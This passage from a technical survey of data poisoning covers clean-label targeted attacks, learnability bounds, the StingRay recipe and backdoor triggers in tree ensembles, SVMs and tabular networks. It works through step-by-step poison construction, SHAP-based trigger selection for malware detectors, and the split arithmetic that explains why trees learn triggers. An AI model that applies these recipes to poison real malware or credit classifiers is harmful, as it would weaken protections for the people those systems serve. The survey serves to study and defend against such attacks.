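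To attack a point x on the circle, the attacker draws a second circle of the same size that touches the true one only at x. Every other point on the second circle lies outside the true one and is therefore negative. The attacker adds random points from the second circle, as many as there are clean examples. The training set then contains positive points on the true circle and negative points on the second.

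A different linear rule explains the data equally well. Under that rule, the negative circle is the true boundary, the attacker made up the positive circle, and x is negative. Any learner therefore misclassifies x half the time when the true rule is drawn at random. Collecting more clean examples doesn't help, because the attacker can match them.

This example depends on data that lie exactly on the boundary. Blum and colleagues also consider data with a margin γ, where all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and at least γ/2 from the boundary. Linear classifiers are then robustly learnable, but the proof uses a learner that memorises. It covers the space with up to (2/γ)ⁿ small balls, where n is the number of features, and gives a new point the label of a training example in the same ball. Poisons in other balls have no effect on that prediction. With a margin of 1/8 and ten features, the cover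 may need about a trillion balls. The learner needs clean examples in nearly all the balls where test points are likely to fall.

For two features, they found a method that needs far fewer examples, a binary search over the possible directions of the boundary. The true rule fixes the path of the search, and correctly labelled poisons can only make the search go further along it. The number of examples needed grows only slightly faster than log(1/γ).

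With many features, exponential growth is unavoidable. For more than 256 features and a margin of 1/8, Blum and colleagues prove that for any learner there is a distribution on which its expected attackable rate exceeds ε unless it has more than

e^((n−1)/128) / (192ε)

examples, for any ε up to 1/16. For an attackable rate of 1%, this works out at 5 examples for 300 features, about 1,300 for 1,000 features and 14 billion for 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. As a lower bound it is almost meaningless for a table with a few hundred columns, but it rules out robust learning in practice for the worst distributions with several thousand.

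### One poison against a support vector machine

The attacker in that bound can add as many points as the training set contains. Against an SVM, a single poisoned point can be enough. Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls this point's label, but the attack can work without that control.

Blum and colleagues place most of the data on a single negative point and spread a small share evenly over half the surface of a high-dimensional ball, where every point is positive. Randomly chosen directions in high dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so a typical positive target has no training example nearby unless the training set is enormous. With high probability, the closest positive example is at least 1.3 away.

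The true boundary, however, passes close to the target. The attacker adds one correctly labelled negative point just beyond the boundary, at most 0.25 from the target. Because an SVM keeps its boundary well away from the nearest examples, the target ends up on the negative side. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest example would also misclassify the target.

The poison and the target are thus close together in the features the model uses but on different sides of the true boundary. This is the collision condition, met here without any learned features. It arises wherever a target is closer to the true boundary than to the training examples of its own class. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, more data helps by filling the space around the target, but with many features this takes a huge number of examples.

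For an attackable rate of 1% with 3,072 features, the SVM needs at least 3.4 billion examples in this construction. The number is this large partly because the learner is an SVM. Blum and colleagues show that if the attacker can add at most t poisons, a different learner needs only about dt/ε examples. For one poison and the same number of features, that is about 300,000, before constants and a logarithmic factor. The same guarantee holds if the attacker can also choose the labels, and for some classes of rules no learner can do much better even when the labels are correct. In the worst case, then, requiring correct labels does little to weaken an attacker who can add only a fixed number of poisons.

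### Rules that correct data can only improve

The cautious interval learner belongs to a family of learners for classes of rules that are closed under intersection. A class is closed under intersection if, for any two rules in it, some rule in the class labels positive exactly the points that both label positive. Rectangles aligned with the axes are an example, because the overlap of two is another such rectangle. A bank uses a rectangle rule if it approves applicants whose income and debts both lie within fixed ranges. Linear classifiers with two or more features are not closed under intersection, since the overlap of two half-planes can be a wedge.

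For closed classes, a method called the Closure algorithm labels a point positive only if every rule that fits the training data does so. The true rule is always among those that fit, so the algorithm never labels a negative point positive. Correct additions eliminate some of the other rules, which can only enlarge the region on which the remaining ones agree. The algorithm may therefore correct old mistakes, but it cannot make new ones. Blum and colleagues derive that

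(21d + 16 ln(3/δ)) / ε

examples keep the attackable rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For rectangles in ten columns, d is 20, and about 49,000 examples suffice for an attackable rate of 1% with 95% confidence. The attacker may add millions of poisons without changing this.

Each branch of a decision tree also marks out a rectangle, but a whole tree combines several. Trees with a limited number of branches are not closed under intersection, so the guarantee doesn't extend to them. Blum and colleagues do prove robust learnability for rules that label up to k separate intervals of a single feature positive, which a one-feature tree can also do. Their learner fits each interval tightly around the positive examples, but tree software commonly puts a split midway between neighbouring examples, so a new, correctly labelled example can shift it.

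Johny (2026), in *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?*, calls a learner insertion-stable if adding correctly labelled data can only shrink the region where it errs. For such a learner, the attackable rate equals the error rate. Johny lists as an open question whether linear classifiers have an insertion-stable learner that is as accurate as possible on clean data. The impossibility theorem above seems to rule out such a learner for two or more features. If an insertion-stable learner's error could always be driven towards zero, its attackable rate could be too, which Blum and colleagues have shown is impossible.

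### Assumptions, and what happens without them

All these results assume that some rule in the class labels every input correctly. Real tabular data rarely satisfy this, since one borrower may repay a loan while another with identical entries defaults. An attacker who takes out a loan with the same recorded details as the target and then defaults adds an exact copy of the target with the opposite label, and that label is correct. The theorems do not cover this attack, which resembles the mislabelled copy that nearly always made Alparslan's random forests misclassify the target.

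The impossibility results also concern the worst-case distribution and an attacker who sees the whole training set. They rule out a general guarantee, but they cannot be used to predict how often an attack will succeed against a particular model, such as the linear malware detector that Suciu and colleagues attacked. The positive results apply more widely because they hold for every distribution on which the true rule belongs to the class.

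Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) let the attacker replace a share η of the training examples with any examples, under any labels. They prove that the lowest error a learner can guarantee on chosen targets is proportional to dη. With ten features and 0.1% of the data replaced, dη is about 1%. When no rule in the class is perfect, *Agnostic Learning Under Targeted Poisoning* shows that the unavoidable extra error grows roughly as √(dη), or about 10% for the same figures. Constants and logarithmic factors change both numbers, but small amounts of poison are evidently much more dangerous when no rule is perfect. Correctly labelled replacements are a special case of this attack, so the learners' guarantees cover them, although an attacker restricted to correct labels may do less damage.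 *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) proposes a definition of clean-label additions for data with noisy labels, where a learner can no longer trust any single example.

Larsen and colleagues study a weaker attacker, who sees the clean training set but not the test point, so only the overall error rate matters. By adding correctly labelled examples, even this attacker can raise the error of learners that are optimal on clean data. One such learner, the one-inclusion graph algorithm, can have an error rate of 25% on a very simple class of rules when the attacker doubles the size of the training set. Bagging, which trains on random resamples and takes a vote, loses only a logarithmic factor. Johny reports a proof by Mehrotra that for some classes every learner must lose that factor.

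In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) let the learner decline to answer, as SpamBayes does when it marks a message "unsure". Their learner receives a stream of T examples, some genuine and some planted, and sees each correct label only after responding. A wrong answer always counts as an error, but declining to answer counts only on genuine examples. For linear classifiers with two features, the learner makes about T^(2/3) errors in total, however many examples the attacker plants. With a million examples, that is about 10,000 errors, or 1%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An attacker can still spoil a chosen prediction by planting many examples, but cannot do so often enough to make the total large.

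## One targeted attack tried on a network, linear models and a random forest

StingRay, the clean-label attack that Suciu and colleagues tried on several kinds of learner, succeeded 70% of the time on a deep network, 50% on one linear SVM, 6% on another, and 34% on a random forest. The attacker could change far more of the features in some tests than in others, which probably explains more of the differences in success rate than the type of classifier does.

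### The recipe

The attacker starts with a target, some training data like the victim's, and a list of the features they are able to change. They then work as follows:

1. Train a substitute model on the available data.
2. Pick a random training example that already has the wanted label and lies within a set distance of the target.
3. Copy a few of the target's feature values into it, chosen at random from those the attacker can change.
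4. Discard the result if it does too much visible damage to the substitute on its own.
5. Retrain the substitute with all the poisons made so far, and go back to step 2 until the target's prediction flips or the budget runs out.
6. Call off the attack if the target has not flipped or if overall performance has dropped too far.

Each poison receives a different handful of values, so no single poison changes much. Suppose a malicious app has 50 features that the attacker can copy, and each poison receives ten. With 77 poisons, each feature ends up in about 15 harmless apps that may not have had it before. The detector learns to treat all 50 of the malicious app's copied features as signs of a harmless app.

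For images, step 3 is a form of feature collision. The attacker changes pixels until the poison's values in the network's third hidden layer come close to the target's. Suciu and colleagues chose this middle layer as a compromise, because poisons that match the target at an earlier layer transfer better to other networks but require larger changes to the pixels.

### The four victims

The network classified CIFAR-10 images with 78% accuracy. For each target, the attacker aimed for the class the network ranked second, which is probably the easiest wrong answer to produce.

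One SVM was Drebin, an Android malware detector with 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions an app requests. The attacker adds altered harmless apps to the training set so that Drebin classifies a malicious app as harmless.

The other SVM used 72 features to predict which known software vulnerabilities would be exploited. The attacker has a working exploit and wants to prevent a warning about the vulnerability it targets. They cannot add training examples, which come from public vulnerability databases, but they can post tweets about other, unexploited vulnerabilities until those vulnerabilities' tweet-based features resemble the target's.

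The random forest predicted which organisations would suffer a data breach. Its 74 features included misconfigured servers and appearances on blacklists of malicious internet addresses. The attacker plans to hack one organisation and first manipulates the blacklist records of others that have reported no breach.

| Victim | Attacks tried | Most poisons allowed | Average poisons | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
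| Convolutional network, images | 100 | 64 | 16 | 70% |
| Linear SVM, Android malware | 1,717 | 425 | 77 | 50% |
| Linear SVM, exploits | 1,932 | 20 | 7 | 6% |
| Random forest, data breaches | 2,002 | 50 | 18 | 34% |

These are white-box results. The figure of 16 for the network may be a median, since the paper elsewhere gives a mean of 18 and a median of 16. The attacked models kept 97% to 100% of their earlier performance on test data. The network's performance fell slightly because it also began to misclassify other images similar to the target.

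The forest's 34% success rate is the average of two results. The attack succeeded 5% of the time when the attacker controlled only a limited number of the blacklist features, and 63% of the time when they controlled more.

### Whether the poisons kept their labels

Suciu and colleagues built real apps to test whether the attacker's changes would alter their harmless labels. They tried to build 25,482, failed to produce a valid file for 5,850, and submitted the other 19,632 to VirusTotal, which collects antivirus verdicts. For 7,785 of these, VirusTotal now classified even the unaltered base app as malicious, probably because antivirus products had improved since the dataset was created. Of the remaining 11,847, 10,536 (89%) kept their harmless label after the attacker's changes.

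The check covers a weaker attack than the one in the table. These apps were changed only in the manifest, a file that lists an app's permissions and components, and manifest features make up about 40% of the total. With only those changes, the attack succeeded 32% of the time instead of 50%, provided that every poison kept its label. In a real attack, about one poison in nine would be labelled as malware, which would train the detector to catch the target.

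For the images, the researchers relied on an earlier study in which people still labelled pictures correctly with up to 14% of the pixels changed. The attack changed fewer than 110 pixels per image on average. A limit on the number of changed pixels is hard to compare with the usual bound of 8 steps, which limits how much each pixel changes. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) lists StingRay among attacks whose changes a human labeller would notice.

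The other two victims use labels that record events. A tweet doesn't change whether an exploit exists, and a false blacklist entry doesn't change whether an organisation has reported a breach. But one version of the attack on the forest involves hacking other organisations so that they appear on blacklists. If anyone discovers and reports those break-ins, the labels change and the poisons stop working. This is presumably the version with the 63% success rate, because a hacked organisation can appear on every blacklist, while an attacker who compromises a single blacklist controls only the features drawn from it.

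### Control over features

The attack succeeded eight times as often on one SVM as on the other, although both are the same kind of classifier. The forest's two results differ even more, with the same model and data. The malware SVM and the forest differ by only 16 percentage points.

A linear model illustrates why it matters how many features the attacker can control. Suppose a malicious app has ten suspicious features, each with a weight of 0.3, and the detector adds up the weights, subtracts 1 and flags any positive score. The app scores 2. If the poisons lower all ten weights to 0.05, the score falls to −0.5 and the app passes. If the attacker can copy only four of the features, lowering those four weights to 0.05 leaves a score of 1. The four weights would have to fall below −0.2 to flip the prediction, which means the detector would have to treat those features as signs that an app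 is harmless. Other malware in the training set has the same features, which pushes the weights back up.

An attacker who cannot change some features can instead choose base examples that already match the target on those features. Suciu and colleagues attribute the 6% to a shortage of such examples. If the database holds no similar vulnerability, the attacker needs more poisons and reaches the limit of 20 before the attack succeeds.

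A tree has a similar weakness. A poison changes a tree's prediction mainly by landing in the same leaf as the target. If the tree splits on organisation size, which the attacker cannot alter, a poison made from a small organisation will not reach the leaf of a large one, regardless of the blacklist data.

The network, by contrast, showed no sign of being harder to attack when the attacker could change only part of each image. Success was 70%, 71% and 78% when the attacker could change a quarter, half or three-quarters of the image, compared with 70% for the whole image. With 100 targets per test, the apparent gain at three-quarters could be chance. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information and the network combines evidence from the whole image, so one region can probably substitute for another, which few columns in a table can do.

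### Differences in budget and training

The attack could add at most 50 poisons to the random forest's training set, about 4% of the total, and at most 425 to the malware detector's, or 0.5%. Most of the failed attacks on the malware detector had reached that limit, so a higher one might have raised the 50% success rate.

The malware detector also performed better than the forest. Its F1 score, which combines the share of positives a model finds with the share of its alarms that are right, was 94%, compared with 60% for the forest. A model as weak as the forest may classify many of its targets correctly by only a small margin, which would make them easy to flip.

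The victim models differed most in how they were trained on the poisons. The researchers trained the SVM from scratch on a mix of clean and poisoned apps. The network was already trained on clean images, and they updated all its layers using batches of 32 images containing 4, 16 or 32 poisons. They used whichever mixture worked best and continued until the attack appeared to succeed or the poisons ran out.

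If the 16 poisons were spread evenly through 50,000 training images, they would make up 0.03% of the data. They made up at least 12.5% of these batches, about 400 times as much. In the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, where networks were trained from scratch on an ordinary mixture of clean and poisoned images, feature collision succeeded only 1.3% of the time even with 500 poisons. StingRay's 70% success rate therefore applies to a developer who updates a finished model on small batches that an attacker can fill, and does not show that networks are easier to poison than SVMs.

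### Poisons made on the wrong substitute

Suciu and colleagues also tested attackers who know less, and here too the features mattered more than the learning algorithm. Against the network, poisons made on a shallower substitute succeeded 65% of the time and those made on a narrower one 67%, close to the 70% for a white-box attacker. Against the malware detector, poisons made on a linear substitute trained by another method succeeded 33% of the time and those made on an SVM with different regularisation 35%, compared with 50% for a white-box attacker.

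Part of that drop occurred because an attacker using StingRay calls off any attack that fails on the substitute. With the differently regularised SVM, 48% of the attacks would have worked if the attacker had carried them all out.

Hiding features from the attacker did much more to protect the malware detector. When the attacker's substitute model used 60% of the features, the success rate fell to 12%, and with 20% it fell to 3%. A security company therefore benefits more from keeping some of its features secret than from hiding its choice of algorithm, at least for a linear detector of this kind. On the network, an attacker who saw only the central 39% of each image still succeeded 63% of the time.

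### Later tests on shared data

Di and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison of a linear model with networks, because they used gradient matching and CIFAR-10 images for both. Their linear SVM classified images as animals or machines. With 100 poisons, or 0.2% of the training images, the attack succeeded in seven of ten runs when each pixel could change by at most 8 steps, and in all ten when the limit was 16. These figures are for the poisons alone, although the paper is mainly about an attacker who also adds images to cancel out the poisons and later has those images deleted.

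Gradient matching suits an SVM well. An example x with label y, either +1 or −1, adds max(0, 1 − y·s(x)) to the loss, where s(x) is the model's score. The gradient with respect to the weights is −y·x as long as y·s(x) is below 1, and zero once the example is comfortably on the right side. The poisons and the target have the same y here, because the attacker computes the target's gradient under the wrong class. Leaving out the intercept, the quantity that the attacker minimises becomes

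B = 1 − (t · Σp) / (‖t‖ ‖Σp‖),

where t is the target's list of pixel values and the sum runs over the poisons that still have a gradient. The model's weights no longer appear. In a deep network, the alignment between the gradients can fade as the weights change, but here it lasts until the SVM fits the poisons comfortably. A change of 8 steps hardly moves one image towards the target, but a hundred poisons shifted in the same direction push the weights together.

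On the ten-class task, with 300 poisons and a limit of 16 steps, the attack succeeded in between three and five of the five runs on each of six network designs. In a separate set of six runs on a ResNet-18, it succeeded twice with 250 poisons and five times with 500. The SVM seems to have needed fewer poisons, but its task had only two classes. It also misclassified 18% of validation images without any attack, so unless the researchers screened their targets, one or two of the ten successes could be ordinary mistakes.

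Other studies keep the data and targets the same across more learners, but their poisoned examples have wrong labels. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered a few bytes in software files so that antivirus engines misjudged them, then retrained eight malware detectors on the result. The attacker never sets a label, but the training set contains malware marked harmless and harmless files marked as malware. The attacker obtains the mislabelled copy of the one-shot attack by deceiving the labeller.

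With five poisons per target and Microsoft Defender as the labeller, the attack's success rate ranged from 23% to 100% across eight detectors. It differed widely even between two networks that both read a file as an image, at 23% for one and 92% for the other. With 100 poisons per target, the success rate was between 93% and 100% on all eight detectors.

Alparslan found a similar effect of budget with wrongly labelled copies of the target. On one table, a single copy flipped every target in the random forest but only 23% in CatBoost. Three copies flipped 93% in CatBoost, while five flipped only 2% in logistic regression. Across all 30 tables, a single copy failed to flip only 16 targets in the forest. Each of these had an exact duplicate with the true label in the training set, so clean points like the target can affect a forest's prediction as much as the poison does.

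*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) tested whether poisons made for one kind of learner work on another. It used handwritten digits, with poisons made on SVMs and other simple models, against networks and random forests. The forests proved "quite robust". However, the attack aimed to lower overall accuracy, and some digits changed so visibly that their labels may no longer have been clean. The usual methods for making poisons need gradients, which a forest does not have, so an attacker must first make the poisons on another model. StingRay avoids this on tabular data because it copies feature values, which needs no gradient.

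Targeted clean-label poisons have been tested more narrowly. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* tested transfer only from one network to another, as did Di and colleagues, and Suciu and colleagues used only linear substitutes for the malware SVM. None of these experiments shows whether a correctly labelled poison made on a linear model would also make a forest misclassify the same target. The data breach table would suit such a test because an SVM, a forest and a small network could all train on the same altered rows.

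## Backdoor triggers in tree ensembles and other tabular models

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a tree ensemble without computing gradients. They write an unusual value for a feature such as file size into some training rows that already belong to the class they want predicted, without changing the labels. If the trees learn to split on that value, the model later assigns the attacker's chosen class to any row that contains it. Experimenters have done this to LightGBM, XGBoost and a random forest, with success rates close to 100% in some tests. The rates fall sharply when the attacker can edit only a few features.

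### How a tree comes to split on a trigger

Training a decision tree starts with all the rows in one group, called a node. The algorithm tries many tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold, and keeps the test that leaves the two resulting groups purest. It then does the same inside each group. A common measure is the Gini impurity,

1 − Σₖ pₖ²,

where pₖ is the share of the node's rows that belong to class k. With two classes, the impurity is 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 for a pure group. To score a test, the algorithm averages the impurity of the two groups, weighted by their size.

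Suppose a table has 1,000 programs, 500 benign and 500 malicious, so its Gini impurity is 0.500. An attacker sets one feature of 50 benign programs to the same value, which no other program has. A split on that value puts those 50 in one group, whose impurity is 0, and leaves 450 benign and 500 malicious programs in the other, whose impurity is 0.499. The weighted average is 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 0.499 = 0.474, a reduction of 0.026.

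A natural feature often reduces impurity much more. If a test on file size puts 400 benign and 100 malicious programs on one side, and 100 benign and 400 malicious programs on the other, both groups have an impurity of 0.32. The reduction is 0.18, so the algorithm splits on file size first.

The trigger can still win further down the tree. In a node with n rows, of which a share q is malicious, isolating k triggered benign rows lowers the impurity by

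2q²k/(n − k).

For the undivided table, this gives the 0.026 above. Suppose the split on file size puts 40 of the triggered programs on the mostly benign side and 10 on the mostly malicious side. Isolating the 40 lowers the impurity of their node by only 0.007, while isolating the 10 lowers the impurity of theirs by 0.026. The trigger therefore lowers impurity most where benign programs are the minority. Most malware also ends up there, so the attacker needs the split on that side.

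If splits on natural features separate a group of malware from every benign program, that group contains none of the triggered training rows, which are all benign. Splitting on the trigger there would not improve the fit, so malware that lands in the group is classified as malware with or without the trigger. The trigger also has no effect if the tree reaches its limit on depth or number of leaves before a split on the trigger becomes the best available.

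A tree can isolate a trigger value outside the feature's normal range with one threshold, but it needs two for a value inside the range, one on each side. A trigger made of several common values is harder still to learn, because no single test isolates the triggered rows and the training algorithm chooses each test without considering later ones.

Random forests add another obstacle because each split usually considers only a random subset of the features. A common rule is to consider the square root of the number of features, which is about 12 for a dataset with 135. A one-feature trigger is then available at only about 9% of splits, while at least one feature of a 30-feature trigger is available at about 96%.

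### Why boosted trees gain little from easy rows

XGBoost and LightGBM choose splits by how much they would correct the current model's errors. Let p be the probability of "malicious" that the trees built so far give to a row, and let y be 1 if the row is malicious and 0 if it is benign. A group of rows gets the score

G²/(H + λ),

where G is the sum of p − y over the group, H is the sum of p(1 − p), and λ is a constant that keeps the corrections small. The algorithm prefers splits whose two groups have a much higher combined score than the undivided group.

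For 50 triggered benign rows and λ = 1, the score depends heavily on how well the model already classifies them:

| Current probability of "malicious" | G | H | Score of the 50 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 46 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 4.5 | 368 |

If the model already recognises the rows as benign from their other features, it gains almost nothing by splitting on the trigger.

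Each tree also has a limited effect, changing the log-odds of the rows in a leaf by −G/(H + λ) times a learning rate, often 0.1. For the rows at p = 0.5, the change is −0.19. A malicious program with log-odds of 3, or a probability of about 95%, would need more than 16 such reductions before the model called it benign. Every reduction also improves the fit of the triggered benign rows, so later trees gain less from the trigger. The model can therefore fit all the poisons while the trigger is still too weak to outweigh the evidence against real malware. An attacker can avoid this, much as Kirci and Gursoy did with texts, by putting the trigger into benign programs that the model would otherwise misclassify.

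### Choosing triggers for malware detectors

Severi and colleagues attacked two malware detectors trained on EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs. Its training set has 300,000 benign and 300,000 malicious programs, each described by 2,351 features. One detector was a LightGBM model with 100 trees of 31 leaves each, or 3,000 splits in total. The other, EmberNN, was a neural network with four fully connected layers.

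The attacker uploads benign programs that contain the trigger and later puts it into new malware. The attacker chooses the trigger using SHAP, which divides a model's output for one input among the input's features. The contributions add up to the log-odds, and positive ones push towards "malicious" and negative ones towards "benign". Adding up a feature's contributions over the dataset shows how much the model relies on it and in which direction.

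Severi and colleagues used this information in two ways. In the independent strategy, the attacker takes the features with the largest total contributions, ignoring sign, and picks a value for each one separately, either its rarest value or a common value that pushes the model only weakly towards either class. After three or four features, the combination no longer matches any real program.

The combined strategy builds a trigger that real programs already contain:

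1. Pick the feature that pushes most strongly towards "benign".
2. Pick a value of that feature that is common and also pushes towards "benign".
3. Set aside all programs that lack this value.
4. Repeat with the remaining programs until the trigger is long enough.

Hundreds or thousands of genuine programs can have every value of a trigger built this way, even one with 32 features, so poisons that contain it are harder to pick out.

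### LightGBM against a network

The table shows how often each model missed malware containing the trigger, counting only samples that a clean model recognised without the trigger. The triggers come from the independent strategy with common values, and each figure is the average of five runs.

| Poisoned programs | LightGBM, 4 features | LightGBM, 8 features | LightGBM, 16 features | Network, 16 features | Network, 32 features | Network, 128 features |
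|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (0.25%) | 34% | 69% | 98% | – | – | – |
| 3,000 (0.5%) | 44% | 90% | 99% | 79% | 87% | 98% |
| 6,000 (1%) | 60% | 97% | 100% | 63% | 80% | 98% |
| 12,000 (2%) | 80% | 100% | 100% | 46% | 72% | 97% |

With 16 features, LightGBM was clearly easier to attack than the network, probably because a tree can isolate one exact value with a couple of splits, whereas a network combines all 2,351 features and needs a larger change. The attack lowered LightGBM's accuracy on clean programs by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so ordinary testing would not have revealed it.

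As the number of poisons rose, the attack succeeded more often against LightGBM but less often against the network. The researchers do not explain the drop. They found that triggers from the independent strategy often made a clean network classify benign programs as malicious, so the poisons probably had to counteract that effect first.

Triggers from the combined strategy did better against the network, with success rates of 88% to 89% for 16 features and about 95% for 32. These rates hardly changed between 3,000 and 12,000 poisons, which suggests that poisoning may not account for all of the success. Combined triggers consist of values typical of benign programs, so adding them to malware might fool even a clean model. The published results for the network start at 3,000 poisons, so they don't show how often the triggers would succeed without poisoning. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label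 Malware Backdoors* avoids this problem in newer tests on LightGBM by counting only malware that a clean model still detects with the trigger in place.

The attacker does not need the victim's model or all of its data. A trigger chosen with a LightGBM model trained on 20% of the data worked almost as well as one chosen with all of it (a difference of about 4 percentage points). Severi and colleagues used the network to choose a 16-feature trigger, then attacked LightGBM with 1% poison. LightGBM's accuracy on triggered malware fell by about 82 points.

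### Triggers that leave the program working

Most of these triggers could not exist in real files. Many EMBER features are hashed counts, which an attacker can't easily set to a chosen value by editing the program. Some of the 35 unhashed features depend on each other. For example, adding a writable section also raises the total number of sections. That left Severi and colleagues with 17 features their tool could set independently. One of their triggers required, among other things, a file size of exactly 1,202,385 bytes, 279 web addresses and a timestamp from September 2011.

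They describe the resulting loss of effectiveness as slight, but some of their figures show a large one. The strategy that had reached 100% success on LightGBM with 16 unrestricted features succeeded 44% of the time in the runs they used to test defences, which had 1% poison and only the 17 editable features. They also report 55% for an attacker who could only query the model, whom they call slightly weaker than one with full access, so results evidently varied. Raising the poison to 2% brought success on LightGBM close to that of the unrestricted attack at 1%.

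LightGBM's greater vulnerability also disappeared under these restrictions. With the rarest value of each feature as the trigger, the attack succeeded 41% of the time on LightGBM and 59% on the network. The combined strategy succeeded 17% of the time on LightGBM and 15% on the network. When the attacker used the other model to choose the trigger, the rates were 45% on LightGBM and 43% on the network. Which model is easier to poison therefore depends on which features the attacker can edit.

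The researchers also checked whether the poisoned programs would keep their labels. They tried to insert the LightGBM trigger into 100 benign and 100 malicious programs, then ran the modified programs in a sandbox, an isolated system that monitors what a program does. The insertion tool failed on 25 of the benign programs, mostly because they were already larger than the file size the trigger required. The other 75 still counted as benign, and two commercial antivirus products also classified them as benign, so their labels were still correct.

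The malware was harder to modify, and the trigger could be added to only 47 of the 100 malicious programs without stopping their malicious behavior. The success rates above apply only if the attacker can add the trigger to any malware, so they overstate the threat from existing malware. An attacker who writes new malware, however, can design it around the trigger.

### PDF files and Android apps

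Severi and colleagues then used the combined strategy to attack Drebin, the Android malware detector based on a linear SVM, and a random forest that detects malicious PDF files. Earlier attacks on Drebin and on the breach-prediction forest had each aimed at one target, but here a single trigger was meant to work on any malicious file.

The PDF dataset had 10,000 files with 135 features. With a 30-feature trigger in 1.5% of the training set, the forest missed an average of 79% of triggered malware. Results varied widely between runs at smaller budgets. The researchers attribute this variation to the small dataset and to bugs in their editing tool that limited which files they could poison.

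In the attack on Drebin, the attacker was limited to adding hardware-component and permission features so that apps would keep working. The attacker reduced the 545,000 features to 991, trained a LightGBM substitute on them and used it to choose a 30-feature trigger. With 2% of the training set poisoned, the SVM missed an average of 57% of triggered malware.

These results show that a trigger chosen using a tree ensemble can work on a linear model. They do not show that forests are easier to poison than SVMs, because the data and the editable features differed and the attacker knew more about the forest. Poisoned apps that a linear SVM already classifies correctly by a comfortable margin contribute no gradient, so only apps near the boundary or on the wrong side of it increase the trigger's weight.

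### One-feature triggers in ordinary tables

Malware triggers usually need many features because the values have to be realistic. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) instead moved a single numerical feature 10% beyond its normal range in *Tabdoor*, a study of transformers for tabular data that was later retitled. In a table of forest plots, this gave an elevation of 4,057 metres. In the clean-label version, they did not select particular rows within the attacker's class or optimise the value.

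The attacks mainly targeted three neural networks for tabular data. TabNet selects features step by step, somewhat like a decision tree. FT-Transformer uses attention to weigh each feature in light of the others, and SAINT adds attention between rows. A later version of the study added XGBoost. The four real datasets covered plots of forest land (CovType), particle collisions (HIGGS), loans (LOAN) and astronomical objects (SDSS).

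The clean-label attack's success rate exceeded 90% in most tests on the three networks. The exceptions were SAINT on CovType and SDSS, the two datasets with more than two classes. On CovType, SAINT's success rate levelled off at 75% even when every training row of the target class contained the trigger. SAINT's attention between rows may be part of the reason. When Pleiter and colleagues removed it in a test with changed labels, the attack worked better and the model lost about two percentage points of accuracy.

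The attack's success rate against XGBoost approached 100% on HIGGS, LOAN and SDSS with little poison. On CovType it reached 83% with 40% of the target class poisoned. This resistance may be because, as described earlier, rows of the target class already have other features typical of their forest type, so the model can fit them with a weak response to the trigger. That response may be too weak to outweigh the features of a row from another forest type.

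The high attack success rates on two-class tables include some ordinary errors. Clean models were only about 67% accurate on LOAN, and Pleiter and colleagues note that in a two-class problem, misclassifications can count as successful attacks. The success rate on LOAN therefore starts at about a third without any poisoning, though a rate near 100% still requires a working trigger.

The choice of feature can matter a great deal when few rows are poisoned. In tests where the researchers changed the labels, FT-Transformer learned a trigger in one HIGGS feature almost perfectly from about 20 poisoned rows, but did not learn a trigger in another feature from 20 times as many. Triggers worked better in features whose normal values lie close together. An earlier study found that the features a model relies on least make the best triggers, but Pleiter and colleagues found no consistent relationship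 between the model's reliance on a feature and how well it worked as a trigger across their real datasets.

### A share of the class is not a share of the data

Pleiter and colleagues measure the clean-label budget as a share of the target class, because only rows of that class can be poisoned. On CovType, that class has 6,075 of about 372,000 training rows, or 1.6%. A budget of 1% of the class is about 60 rows, or 0.016% of all the data. The attack on XGBoost needed a budget of 40%, about 2,430 rows or 0.65% of the data, to reach a success rate of 83%. An attacker who alters existing rows can poison at most 1.6% of this table, since no other rows have the target label.

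Row counts are a fairer measure than percentages of how much more data an attacker must poison when the labels have to stay correct. On CovType, TabNet learned the trigger from 37 poisoned rows when the attacker could change labels, and needed 121, about three times as many, for comparable success when the attacker could not. The same budgets expressed as percentages appear to differ by a factor of 200, because the first is 0.01% of the whole dataset and the second is 2% of one class.

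On HIGGS and LOAN, Pleiter and colleagues report that the clean-label attack needed twice the poisoning rate of the attack that changes labels. The target class holds about half of the rows in these datasets. If the clean-label rate is again measured as a share of the target class, both attacks needed about the same number of poisoned rows.

The same conversion applies to malware. The 6,000 poisons that make up 1% of the EMBER training set are 2% of its benign programs.

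### What wrong labels make easier

Two other studies report very high success rates for backdoors in classical models, but both use attacks that change the labels. In *CatBack*, the attacker optimises small changes to many features, adds them to randomly chosen rows and gives every altered row the target class label. XGBoost has no gradients, so the attacker computes the changes on TabNet. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 99.9% of the time on CovType for each of the seven possible target classes.

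That is far above the 83% for correctly labelled rows, although the attacks poisoned similar shares of the data (1% and 0.65%). The trigger may explain part of the gap, since *CatBack* changes many features instead of one. The labels probably matter too. When a row from one forest type has the label of another, its remaining features don't fit that label, so the trigger is the best predictor of it.

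A backdoor can fail even when the poisoned rows are given wrong labels. *CatBack* also tests an older trigger from Pleiter and colleagues that sets three features to their most common values. On a census table with 2% of the rows poisoned and relabelled, this trigger succeeded only 19% of the time against XGBoost. Trees split on one feature at a time, and none of the three values is unusual by itself, which may explain the low rate. But the same kind of trigger succeeded 99% of the time on a bank marketing table, so the result also depends on the data.

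*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* stamps a white 3×3-pixel square on small images and relabels them as the attacker's class. With 5% to 20% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded 97% to 99% of the time on logistic regression and more than 99% of the time on a linear SVM and a random forest, so all three models can learn a trigger. These results don't show how much the models would rely on the trigger if every image kept its correct label.

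### Tabular foundation models

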